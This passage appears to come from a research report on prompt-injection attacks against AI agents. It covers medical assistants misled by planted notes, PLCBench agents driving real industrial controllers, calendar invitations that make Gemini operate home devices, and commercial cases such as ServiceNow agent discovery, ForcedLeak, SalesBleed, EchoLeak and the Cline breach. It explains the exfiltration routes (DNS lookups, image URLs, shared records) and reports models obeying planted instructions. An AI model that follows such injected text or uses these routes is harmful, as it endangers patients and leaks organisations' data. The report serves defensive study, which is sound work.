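In October 2025, the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on larger models. This time, malicious code in the browser altered the patient's first message before sending it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. The larger models of the time were clearly vulnerable, but fifteen runs of one scenario are too few to rank them, and newer models have since replaced them.

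In both tests, the attacker controls something between the patient and the model, so the attacker's instruction arrives inside the patient's message. Training a model to distrust retrieved documents wouldn't help, because the instruction isn't in one. An outsider who can only plant text in a document might have less success.

### One planted note, several models

*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) gives less control to the attacker, who can add one passage to the end of a patient's record but can't change the question or the system. The paper also tests whether a group of models that discuss a case resists the attack better than a single model. One of its two group systems, MDAgents, gives each case to a single "clinician" or a team, depending on the case's complexity. The other, MedAgents, has several "specialists" discuss each case until they agree.

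The main test used 591 questions from the United States medical licensing exam. For each question, the researchers picked a wrong answer at random and wrote eight passages in favour of it. Two of the passages contain orders to the model, one to ignore its instructions and the other to adopt a persona that disregards evidence. The other six use persuasion, presenting the wrong answer as a natural continuation of the case, the finding of an invented study, the consensus of a specialist team, an alert from hospital software, one specialist's opinion or a logical conclusion.

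In one case, the correct treatment for a newborn exposed to HIV was a preventive drug. After reading a planted note about expert consensus, MDAgents recommended reassuring the parents instead.

The table shows how often an attack changed a correct answer to the attacker's chosen one, averaged over the eight passages.

| System and model | Correct without an attack | Changed to the attacker's answer | Changed despite the researchers' defence |
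|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen3.8-27B | 90.9% | 28.7% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents, Qwen3.8-27B | 89.3% | 26.8% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents, Qwen3.8-27B | 90.4% | 21.7% | 4.2% |
| Single model, Llama-3.3-70B | 83.2% | 52.2% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents, Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4% | 60.9% | 7.4% |

Discussion helped a little with Qwen, but with Llama, MDAgents did worse than a single model. Most members of an MDAgents team using Llama agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of the records without an attack and in almost two thirds under attack. A group can outvote a mistaken member only if the others are right, and every member had read the same planted note. Xia's grid gate failed for much the same reason, since it relied on the same false data as the agent it was checking.

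Further training on medical data didn't protect the systems either. With MedGemma, a model trained this way, the attacks succeeded in 53.7% of cases against MDAgents and 44.9% against MedAgents, although this test used only 100 questions.

The averages combine two different weaknesses, one to direct orders and one to persuasive passages. The single Llama model followed the two direct orders almost every time (98.2% and 99.6%), but direct orders are also the easiest attacks to detect. PromptGuard 2, a classifier that looks for injected instructions, caught all of them but none of the persuasive passages. Average success rates for the six persuasive passages ranged from 18% for MedAgents with Qwen to 48% for MDAgents with Llama. A filter that looks for commands would therefore miss a large part of the problem, since a false consultation note contains no command.

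### Checking a note against the patient

When a model had followed a planted passage, Sakib and colleagues separately asked it whether the patient's findings supported the passage. The model rejected the passage 84% to 89% of the time. It had enough medical knowledge to recognize that the passage was unsupported but didn't use it while answering the original question.

Their defence makes this check a separate step. A small model labels each sentence in the record as either a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or a judgement, such as a diagnosis or recommendation. A larger model then looks for judgements that support the system's answer. If it finds any, it checks every judgement in the record against the findings alone. The software deletes the judgements that fail, and the system answers again.

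The defense reduced the attack's success rate to 3.7–7.4%, and accuracy when there was no attack changed by less than one percentage point. It was less effective on a benchmark with free-text answers and unsafe advice in retrieved documents, where the share of harmful answers fell from 27–33% to 12–20%.

The researchers also tested more capable attackers on 100 exam questions. Attackers who knew how the defence worked succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases. An attacker that could see each answer and revise its own text up to five times succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. A hospital should therefore be wary of letting anyone who can write to a record repeatedly see the assistant's answers.

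The defence can also remove good advice. A true note in the record raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen from 89% to 98%, but the defence reduced it to 93%. On the hardest set of questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence reduced it to 52%. The checking model keeps a note only if it can confirm it from its own knowledge, so it tends to discard specialist advice on the questions where that advice would help most.

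It also accepts the findings as they stand, so it can't detect a falsified laboratory result.

### A report-writing application

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested a more complete application that writes medical reports, including reports on suspected Covid-19. Its agent retrieves patient details and similar chest X-rays and runs Covid-Net, a separate image-recognition program that estimates the probability of Covid-19. Kearns copied the design of an existing application but used invented patients. The experiment used five small commercial models and 500 attack trials.

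Kearns considered three kinds of attacker. A logged-in user could alter the data their browser sent to the application. Someone with access to clinical notes could write instructions in them, and someone with access to the X-ray database could hide instructions among its records.

The logged-in user succeeded in 59% of trials. The application assembled the model's input on the user's side, outside the database's access controls. It also reused one stored conversation for different requests, so an injection in one user's request could retrieve another patient's report. Kearns removed this route by assembling the input on the server but did not test again.

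The redesign also divided the work among four agents. Each could access only the data it needed and a short list of permitted tools, and none kept its conversation history. The table compares the two designs under attacks through the notes and the X-ray database.

| Attacker's goal | Trials per design | Success, original design | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the Covid-19 result through the notes | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
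| Change the Covid-19 result through the X-ray database | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Make an agent misuse a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |

In these trials, the redesigned system stopped every attack that misused a tool or replaced the report, and it disclosed no patient records. In six of the seven tool attacks it stopped, the model still attempted the forbidden call and the list of permitted tools blocked it, so the redesign did not necessarily make the models harder to fool.

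That approach can't stop an agent from reporting a false diagnosis, because reporting diagnoses is its job. Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the Covid-19 result or its probability. Two planted notes that looked like a physician's instructions worked on all five models in both designs.

An attacker who can write clinical notes could mislead a doctor without any model, but here the notes could also override the result from Covid-Net, which had examined the X-ray itself. Kearns suggests, but did not test, having ordinary software copy this result into the report after the model has written its part, so that planted text cannot change it.

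Kearns wrote the attacks and scored them alone, ran each scenario once per model and design, and grouped them by goal only after seeing the results. The difference between 76.7% and 73.3% is one trial. Because the redesign changed many things at once, the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

### From an exam answer to a hospital order

None of these medical studies altered an order in a working hospital. Sakib and colleagues changed answers to exam questions, Lee and colleagues changed advice in simulated conversations, and Kearns changed reports about fictitious people.

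A planted note could alter a patient's treatment only if the assistant had permission to enter orders or a clinician acted on its advice. The order might then have to pass dose limits in the prescribing software and checks by a pharmacist and a nurse. The experiments included none of these steps, so a 94.4% success rate measures how often an attack changed the model's advice, not how often patients would receive the wrong drug.

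An attack could be harder or easier with real records than the exam questions suggest. Real records are longer and spread across many notes, so the assistant might never retrieve the planted one. But exam questions supply the findings needed to reach the right answer, and a false note would be harder to disprove in a real record with missing tests.

Researchers can't safely plant false notes in real patients' records, but they could plant them in a copy of a hospital's ordering system with invented patients and ask practising doctors and pharmacists to use it. This would measure how often staff catch a false recommendation, which current studies leave out.

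### A calendar invitation that operates home devices

Unlike the medical studies, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) reports attacks that targeted a commercial product and had real physical effects. The researchers demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on Google's Gemini-powered assistants, using their own accounts and devices. One was the covert Zoom stream that Brodt and colleagues used to illustrate their kill chain. In others, the assistant opened windows and turned on a boiler in an apartment.

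To operate a home device, the attack crosses four boundaries:

- From a stranger to the user's calendar. The attacker sends an invitation and needs no access to the user's account.
- From the calendar to the model. The user asks about upcoming events, and the assistant retrieves the invitation.
- From one agent to another. Text retrieved by the calendar agent leads the model to call the agent for Google Home.
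- From software to the building. Google Home sends the command to the device.

The attack can fail at the calendar, since Brodt and colleagues note that the assistant isn't guaranteed to retrieve the planted event.

Nassi and colleagues rated the risks with a method adapted from a car security standard. They scored an attack's impact on finances, daily operations, safety and privacy, and used the highest of the four scores. They calculated likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3 for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and the user's involvement.

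For example, suppose an attack requires only a laptop (3) and no special skill (3), works at any time (3), requires the victim's email address (2), takes less than a day to prepare (3) and begins when the user asks about meetings (2). These illustrative scores average 16 ÷ 6 = 2.67, which the method classes as "very likely". Opening a window counts as a severe impact because a burglar could get in, so the risk would be "very high". Turning on a boiler has only a moderate safety impact, so the risk would be "high".

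The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. None of the six likelihood scores measures how often the model obeys the instruction or how often criminals try such attacks, so the scores can't be used to predict how many homes will be attacked. "Very likely" means that an attack is easy to attempt, which is evidence against the common objection that attacks on AI systems require rare expertise and expensive hardware.

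The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google added classifiers that look for injected text, stricter handling of links, and more requests for user confirmation before sensitive actions. The researchers estimated that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Google described the techniques as "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had sent it videos of all 14 attacks.

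Home devices have few safeguards beyond the assistant. A window that opens on command has no supervisor to approve the command and usually no separate safety controller, while industrial equipment may have both.

### Real controllers, simulated processes

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on real PLCs from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. The PLCs ran their normal software but controlled simulated tanks and heaters, so the researchers could create dangerous conditions without damaging equipment.

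The agent in this experiment belongs to the attacker. It can already reach the controller over the network and receives a description of the process, limited readings from it and a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank more than 85% full. It has to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values affect the process, within 100 actions and one hour. To succeed, it must maintain the harmful condition for 30 seconds. A separate program checks this using recorded data, not the agent's claims.

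The researchers paired each controller with four processes and tested five models three times on each pair, which made 240 runs.

| Stage | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read a value from the controller | 142 |
| Changed any value | 141 |
| Changed a value used by the process | 137 |
| Caused a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Maintained the harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 (31.3%) |

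The average success rate was 31.3%, but it varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, including at least one on every pairing of controller and process, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 (19.3%). The researchers counted refusals as failures, so the rates reflect the models' willingness to take part as well as their skill.

Almost all the early failures involved two controllers. The agents found the Beckhoff controller in all 60 runs but read a value from it in only 12, and they found the Mitsubishi controller in 12 of 60. Zhou and colleagues consider this difficulty a delay rather than a dependable defence, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes overcame it. When the researchers replaced the four controllers with a software version that used one common protocol, the agents changed a value that affected the process in all 60 runs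 and maintained the harmful condition in half of them.

Once agents could change relevant values, the physical process became the main obstacle. In runs where they got that far, they succeeded in 25 of 34 with the single tank but only 11 of 33 with four connected tanks, where they had to keep one tank very full and another about half full.

The protective logic also left gaps. In the single tank, levels were harmful from 85%, but the controller's recovery logic started at 90%. In the heating process, temperatures were harmful from 130°C, but the automatic cut-out started at 135°C. The researchers chose these values and confirmed in advance that every goal was achievable. A real plant might have narrower gaps, a separate safety system or an operator who intervenes, so 31.3% is not an estimate of how often such attacks would succeed in industry.

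### What carries over to a hijacked assistant

PLCBench's later stages are relevant because a pump responds to a command in the same way regardless of who caused it. However, PLCBench doesn't test whether an outsider could take over an operator's own assistant.

Of the 137 runs that changed a relevant value, 75 (54.7%) maintained the harmful condition. An operator's assistant with permission to change settings might have an advantage over the benchmark's agents, because its developers would already have connected it to the controllers and probably labelled the pumps and valves. This would remove the problem that stopped 98 runs before they read any values.

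The assistant would probably also have more detailed readings. Zhou and colleagues tested their effect in 90 matched pairs of runs, using two controllers and three processes. Among runs that changed a relevant value, 38 of 86 (44.2%) achieved the goal with limited readings, compared with 57 of 89 (64.0%) with detailed readings. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend against automatically giving write permission to everyone who can see detailed data. For an assistant, this would mean that a model that analyses readings should not also be able to change settings.

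The agents in PLCBench, however, were assigned the harmful goal as their task, and successful runs took a median of 42 actions. An assistant hijacked by an instruction hidden in an email would have to keep working against its user for a similar number of steps, unless the attacker knew the plant well enough to specify the right change in advance. An operator might notice unusual readings in the meantime, but PLCBench included no operators, and the researchers did not measure how much time one would have to respond. If a plant followed CISA's advice and gave the assistant no standing access to its controllers, the assistant couldn't make the change itself.

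### Assistants for engineers and control rooms

Some industrial assistants write documents that people then act on. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested six such tasks, including writing maintenance orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. Writing these orders is close to the job of the invented assistant at the water utility.

Across 3,000 trials, 65.1% of the injections succeeded. Instructions hidden in a source document succeeded in 57.0% of trials, compared with 73.2% for those added to the end of the model's prompt. For maintenance orders, attempts to insert false information succeeded 97% of the time, compared with only 27% for attempts to leave information out.

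A Claude Sonnet model was the most resistant of the five, with an overall attack success rate of 10.7%, but inserting false information still worked in 45% of trials. The same attack worked on GPT-4o every time. As in Kearns's experiment, false statements that fit the task worked more often than orders to do something else.

Watson and colleagues scored the results with a program that searched for known signs of each attack. In one trial, the Claude model ignored a planted price but quoted it in a warning. The program may have counted some warnings like this as successful attacks. The researchers also invented the source documents, and no technician acted on the resulting orders.

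There are fewer tests of control room assistants. Li and colleagues tested whether false messages could mislead models that classify incident reports, and Xia tested grid agents with falsified readings. Xia also describes NRT-Bench, in which attackers manipulated teams of AI operators over several turns of conversation in a simulated nuclear control room. The teams lost critical safety functions, but the experiment does not show that nuclear plants use language models in this way.

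Other grid research mainly tests whether an assistant can do its job. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that can switch power lines, reduce customers' supply and adjust voltage in a simulated grid. Its developers tested whether it could repair 39 simulated failures. An attacker who hijacked a similar agent on a real grid could misuse the same tools, but the test didn't measure how easily that could happen.

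None of these experiments covers an assistant for water, building or telecom operators, and none follows an outsider's message through an industrial assistant and its human approval step to a real controller. Watson and colleagues stop at the false work order, and PLCBench starts with an attacker who can already reach the controller.

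## Security researchers' demonstrations on commercial platforms

Security companies have published attacks on products from ServiceNow, Salesforce, Microsoft and Google that organisations use for support tickets, customer records and office documents. Researchers usually choose the agents' permissions in laboratory experiments, but in these commercial products the vendor has already made many of those choices, including through default settings. The demonstrations typically show that one attack worked, without measuring how often it would work.

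### A support ticket that recruits a second agent

The clearest example of an attack moving between agents involves ServiceNow, whose software many large organisations use to handle IT problems and other internal requests. Through a feature called agent discovery, agents in its Now Assist product can pass tasks to one another even if no developer has placed them in the same workflow. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an attacker who could do little more than create tickets could use this feature to read a ticket that the access rules hid from them.

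Costello made two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents available to an administrator. One reads incident tickets in order to categorise and summarise them. The other manages records and can read, create and update tickets. Costello then created an ordinary user who could not read other people's tickets, and used that account to submit a ticket with an instruction hidden in its description. The attack worked as follows:

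1. The administrator asks the first agent to process the new ticket. The agent reads the description and follows the attacker's instruction as well as the administrator's.
2. The instruction requires a change to a record, which is outside the first agent's job. ServiceNow's software looks for another agent that can make the change and finds the record management agent.
3. Text from a restricted ticket ends up in the attacker's ticket.
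4. The attacker opens that ticket and reads the text.

AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection, a form of indirect injection. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test and missed this instruction, but the test did not measure how many others it would catch.

The stolen text never left ServiceNow, so the usual fix, blocking links and images that lead to outside websites, would not have helped. The attacker already had an account and could collect the text from inside. Willison's third condition for data theft, a way to communicate with the outside, is therefore too narrow when the attacker is an employee or contractor, because the agent can pass data through any record that it can write to and the attacker can read.

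### The default settings behind agent discovery

Three conditions allow one Now Assist agent to find another, and ServiceNow's default settings met all of them:

- The language model must support discovery. Both of the models that customers could choose at the time did.
- The agents must belong to the same team. ServiceNow automatically puts agents in one team when an administrator deploys them to the same chat assistant.
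- The agents must be discoverable. ServiceNow marks them as discoverable when an administrator publishes them.

One background component then manages the task and delegates parts of it, while another searches the team for the most suitable agent. According to AppOmni, most users and even administrators don't know these components exist. An administrator who adds a harmless summarising agent and a powerful record-keeping agent to the same chat window may not realise that the first can now call on the second.

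These three defaults let the first agent recruit the second, but they don't make every customer vulnerable. AppOmni says that the attack succeeds only if the agents' tools run autonomously, meaning without a user's approval. ServiceNow sets this separately for each tool. A further setting makes all of an agent's tools autonomous if any one of them is, but it is off by default.

### Whose permissions the agents used

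Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of the user who started the interaction, so both agents in this demonstration ran with the administrator's permissions. The attacker gained the use of those permissions when the first agent read a ticket written by an ordinary user. The second agent then contributed a tool, but no higher permissions.

Running an agent with the current user's permissions prevents one kind of confused deputy problem, such as the patching agent that deleted firewall logs for an employee who had no right to delete them. But it gives no protection when a privileged user makes a harmless request and the harmful instruction comes from somebody else. It also makes senior staff the most useful victims, and IT administrators are among the people most likely to process tickets.

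David C's rule would have stopped the attack by reducing the agent's privileges to those of the ticket's author, who had no right to read the restricted ticket. The rule has a drawback here too, because a support agent may need to compare a new ticket with older ones that its author can't see.

Reading one hidden ticket was the mildest effect AppOmni demonstrated. In other tests, more complex instructions made an agent give the attacker's account an administrator role or, when the system could send email, send the contents of records to an outside address. The possible damage depended on which tools the team's agents had.

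### ServiceNow's response

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to make this clearer. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings.

This response leaves each customer's administrator to learn that agent discovery exists, find out which agents share a team and decide which of their tools need approval. A patch could be installed without understanding the flaw. AppOmni recommends requiring approval for any tool that changes records or sends email, and splitting agents into small teams, each with only the agents needed for one task. Small teams limit the damage but don't prevent the attack, because a planted instruction could still misuse the agents within one team.

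ServiceNow's position is defensible in that each feature worked as designed and customers could change the relevant settings. But the company chose defaults that connected agents automatically, so many customers probably accepted the risk unknowingly.

### A login flaw that gave outsiders control of agents

Costello's other ServiceNow finding, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420), needed no planted text. It let someone without an account run ServiceNow agents as any user whose email address they knew.

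ServiceNow allows outside programs to pass messages to its chatbot, so that employees can use Slack to request a laptop, for example. The software should check both that the program is genuine and that the person using it is who they claim to be. In the connections that ServiceNow had added for AI agents, both checks were weak because every customer's system used the same secret to authenticate the program, and an email address was enough to link the sender to an employee's account, with no second login step.

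AppOmni considered the risk from these two mistakes alone relatively low. The older chatbot can only follow workflows that developers defined in advance. An impostor could have sent the support desk a message in an administrator's name but would not have seen the reply.

Agents made the same flaw far more serious because they can work out their own steps towards a goal. Costello found an internal workflow that could start any active agent, even one the customer had never deployed. One of ServiceNow's example agents could create records in any table, including the tables of users and their roles. Costello used it to create an account with administrator rights, then reset its password and logged in.

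Requiring approval, the safeguard AppOmni recommends against malicious tickets, is useful only if the system has correctly identified the person who approves. The agent's record-creation tool required confirmation before creating the account and again before assigning the role. But the software had already accepted the attacker as the administrator, so the attacker could give both confirmations without seeing the requests.

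A model that resisted every prompt injection would have been just as vulnerable, because the request looked like a normal one from an administrator to create an account. The flaw was therefore a conventional login failure, but the agent allowed an attacker with a false identity to take control of the whole platform.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow repaired it on 30 October. The company replaced the shared secret, removed the example agent and emailed its customers. Customers on ServiceNow's cloud didn't need to act, but those running their own copy had to upgrade. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January, 74 days after the repair. Another vulnerability database, GCVE, lists the flaw's exploitation status as "none", which is mildly reassuring but doesn't rule out an undetected attack.

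The record management agent in the ticket demonstration had the same name as the one ServiceNow removed, so the removal should make that attack harder too. But AppOmni points out that customers can build equally powerful agents. It recommends reviewing new agents before deployment and switching off unused ones, because BodySnatcher could start any agent that was still active.

### Three attacks through one public form

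Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to store details of customers and deals. Its Agentforce product lets companies build AI agents that work with those records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature creates a new sales record when someone submits a form on a company's public website. Any visitor to the website can therefore put text into the company's CRM system without an account.

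Noma Security used this form for an attack called ForcedLeak, which it reported to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker sends a sales enquiry with instructions hidden in its description. When an agent later processes the enquiry, it follows the instructions and retrieves other customer data. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), the description field accepts about 42,000 characters, far more than a normal enquiry needs.

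The attacker also needed a way to get the data out. Salesforce allowed connections only to web domains on an approved list, but the registration of one domain still on the list had expired. Whoever registered it next could receive the data.

Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July and repaired the flaw on 8 September, 42 days after Noma reported it. Noma published its findings on 25 September. Salesforce said its patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs", according to a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce. This blocked the route by which data could leave, but strangers could still submit text through the form, and agents still read it.

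Another attack, PipeLeak, used the same form. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reported in April that Capsule Security had found injection attacks through Salesforce's lead forms and through SharePoint forms connected to Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce described its problem as "configuration-specific".

Zenity Labs then used the lead form for a set of attacks called SalesBleed, which it reported to Salesforce in June 2026. Poireault (2026) explains in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the planted text made an agent collect company names and deal sizes and send them out in a way that evaded Salesforce's control on untrusted URLs.

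This time the data travelled through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up a website's address from its name before connecting. The owner of a domain can see lookups for names within it, so an attacker who owns a domain can receive data written into such a name even if no web page loads. A control that removes suspicious links has to remove them before any program looks up the names they contain.

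Salesforce fixed the weakness in its URL control on 18 August, and Zenity published the attack on 24 September. Zenity's researchers say they could have asked for any data the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts.

SalesBleed also reached a second system, the workplace chat service Slack. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports that the attacker could make Agentforce post a phishing message there. Employees might trust a message from their company's own agent more than an email from a stranger. The repair should help if it removes malicious links from such messages, but a false message can mislead people without a link.

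The form remained an entry point because it has to accept submissions from strangers to serve its purpose. The fixes for ForcedLeak and SalesBleed addressed where data could be sent, and about nine months after the first fix, a new way to send data out made the form useful for attacks again. Zenity warns that the same risk exists in any agent that meets what are essentially Willison's three conditions.

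Limiting what the agent can read would be a more lasting solution. Under David C's rule, an agent that processes a web enquiry would have no access to other customers' records. This would probably interfere less with the agent's work than in the ServiceNow case, because an agent seldom needs one customer's deal size to sort another customer's enquiry. A separate, more privileged agent could do work that needs the full database, as long as it didn't read the original enquiries.

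### Email and document assistants

Office assistants have a similar weakness, but they often search a much wider range of material. Microsoft 365 Copilot can draw on an employee's email and files, so an outsider can get text into its input by emailing the employee.

According to Zenity, Johann Rehberger showed in June 2023 that an attacker could extract data from a Bing assistant through images. The model writes an image address that contains the stolen data, and the application sends the data to the attacker when it tries to load the image. At the Black Hat conference in 2024, Zenity's Michael Bargury demonstrated that an attacker could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, send phishing messages and move to other parts of an organisation.

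Aim Labs published EchoLeak, another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, on 11 June 2025. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, it may retrieve that email along with genuine ones and follow the instructions. Its answer then includes an image address containing private data, and the application loads the image automatically.

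Security companies call such attacks "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open a link or an attachment. The term can be misleading, since EchoLeak still needs the employee to use Copilot and Copilot to retrieve the malicious email. But the employee makes no mistake that training could prevent. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers.

Noma found a comparable weakness, GeminiJack, in Google's Gemini Enterprise, which searches across a company's email, calendars and documents. An attacker could share a document, send an email or create a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. An employee's ordinary search could then bring those instructions into the model's input along with confidential files. The data left through an image address, as in EchoLeak. Google changed how the product retrieves and indexes content.

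EchoLeak and GeminiJack each required only one agent, an assistant that could already search several sources. One successful injection therefore exposed material that an intruder would once have had to collect from separate systems. Connecting more sources makes an assistant more useful but also increases how much data one injection can expose.

### How far to trust the finders

Most of these discoveries come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. On 19 November, AppOmni (2025) announced a product to protect ServiceNow agents, the same day that the press reported its finding about agent discovery. Noma had recently raised $100 million for its agent security platform when it published ForcedLeak (Dissent, 2025, *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*). Zenity sells a product for the platform it attacked (Zenity, *Salesforce Agentforce Security Platform*).

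Security companies' commercial interest in these demonstrations is no reason to doubt that the attacks worked. ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour that AppOmni had reported, and vendors' repairs are further evidence that the flaws were real. The commercial interest is more likely to influence which results companies publish and how they describe them, since they gain little from announcing failed attacks. AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the "most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date" but gives no systematic comparison to support this. It also says that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use the affected ServiceNow applications, which suggests many potential victims but doesn't show how many ran vulnerable versions.

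A demonstration proves that an attack path existed in at least one configuration. To estimate the risk to a typical customer, researchers would also need to know how many customers share that configuration, how often the model follows the planted instructions, and whether filters or staff would stop the attack. ForcedLeak's CVSS score of 9.4 isn't such an estimate, because it doesn't reflect how often an agent will follow those instructions.

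The demonstrations also vary in how much they show about spread. Agent discovery is the only one of the attacks below in which planted text caused one agent to recruit another. BodySnatcher gained control of an agent through a false identity, and the SalesBleed message reached Slack, where a person would still have to believe it. These three went beyond leaking data:

| Case | Entry | Boundary crossed | Permission used | Effect | Vendor's response |
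|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow agent discovery | Ticket from an ordinary user | Ticket author to administrator's agent, then to a second agent | The administrator's | Copied a restricted ticket; in other tests, assigned roles and sent email | Called the behaviour intended and updated its documentation |
| BodySnatcher | Chat interface and a known email address | Outsider to administrator's identity | The administrator's | Created a new administrator account | Repaired it in a week |
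| SalesBleed, Slack attack | Public sales form | Website visitor to CRM agent, then to Slack | The agent's right to post in Slack | Posted a phishing message | Repaired it |

The remaining attacks took data without showing movement to a further agent or system:

| Case | Entry | Boundary crossed | Permission used | Effect | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Public sales form | Website visitor to CRM agent | Access to customer records | Sent data to an expired domain that was still trusted | Blocked untrusted URLs |
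| PipeLeak | Public sales form | Website visitor to CRM agent | Access to customer records | Sent data to the attacker's server | Called it "configuration-specific" |
| SalesBleed, data theft | Public sales form | Website visitor to CRM agent | Access to customer records | Sent data out through DNS | Repaired its URL control |
| EchoLeak | Email | Outside sender to office assistant | Access to the employee's email and files | Sent data out through an image address | Repaired it on its servers |
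| GeminiJack | Shared document, email or invitation | Outside sender to company-wide search | Access to the connected sources | Sent data out through an image address | Changed retrieval and indexing |

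## Incidents in live systems

Researchers demonstrated the attacks on ServiceNow, Salesforce, Microsoft and Google products, but attackers have also planted instructions for AI tools in real intrusions. The best-documented cases involve tools for software developers. In other incidents, attackers stole an AI product's credentials rather than attacking its model, or AI agents entered other organisations' systems without an attacker directing them.

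### Amazon Q: a planted instruction that failed to run

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant that developers can add to the code editor Visual Studio Code. The extension's code is in a public repository, where anyone can propose changes. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that a person claiming responsibility told the news site 404 Media they had proposed a change on 13 July 2025. They said they received "admin credentials on a silver platter" and used them to add a prompt meant to make the assistant wipe data. Amazon released the prompt to users on 17 July in version 1.84.0.

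According to Amazon Web Services' *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access token in the system that builds the extension had broader permissions than it should have. The attacker used the token to put malicious code in the repository, and the release process then included that code automatically. According to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025), Amazon was unaware of this until outside researchers reported a problem on 23 July. Amazon released a clean version the next day.

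AWS says that a syntax error kept the malicious code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' systems. SC Media reports more than 964,000 installations of the extension, but that is the total since its launch, not the number of people who received version 1.84.0.

The attacker got into the position of a supplier by conventional means, through excessive permissions. The incident shows that such a prompt can get past the release checks of a very large software company, in this case Amazon, and stay in an official release for six days. Customers were protected because an error in the attacker's code made it fail before the model could respond to the prompt. The incident therefore does not show whether the assistant would have obeyed.

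### Cline: from a bug report to a software release

In December 2025, Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant, set up an agent running on Anthropic's Claude to sort the bug reports that anyone can submit to its public repository. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, that the agent could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked. Anyone could therefore make the agent run code of their choosing by putting an instruction in the title of a bug report.

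The agent could read the source code and write to bug reports, but it could not change the code. However, it shared temporary storage with a separate nightly process that published new versions of Cline's software. An attacker who tampered with the shared files could run code in the nightly process, which held the publishing credentials.

The flaw stayed open for weeks, and one credential stayed valid even after Cline thought it had dealt with the problem:

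- 1 January 2026. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reports the flaw to Cline privately. Cline doesn't act on the report.
- 27 January. Someone takes the publishing credentials, according to an outside reconstruction, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026).
- 9 February. Khan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials, but it deletes the wrong token for npm, the public library from which developers install its command-line program.
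- 17 February. Someone uses the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version, which stays available for about eight hours.

The unauthorised version added one command, which installed OpenClaw, the agent software that the *AgentWorm* researchers had copied for their experiments. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected computers may have been lower, because one developer or automated system can download a package several times.

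Rizwan says that no malicious code reached users and that nobody accessed their data. His claim that OpenClaw poses no security risk is harder to accept, because OpenClaw has extensive access to the computer it runs on. In the same month, researchers at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, reported add-ons for OpenClaw that contained hidden malicious code. A developer who didn't know OpenClaw was installed would have had no reason to watch for them.

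Cline has confirmed the flaw, the exposed token and the unauthorised release. The evidence that someone used prompt injection to get the token is weaker. Rizwan writes only that an attacker "could" get it that way, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the injection only as something the actor "reportedly" used. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* is more definite about the injection but finds the evidence consistent with a research demonstration rather than a malicious campaign. If its date for the theft is right, someone exploited the flaw 13 days before Khan made it public.

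A review of the agent's permissions would probably have missed the danger, because the route to the publishing credentials ran through storage that the agent shared with the nightly process. The maintenance system's automatic emails in the water utility example created the same kind of problem. Cline's failure was also partly conventional, since the February release could not have happened if Cline had deleted the right token on 9 February.

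### UNC6780: prompts alongside ordinary credential theft

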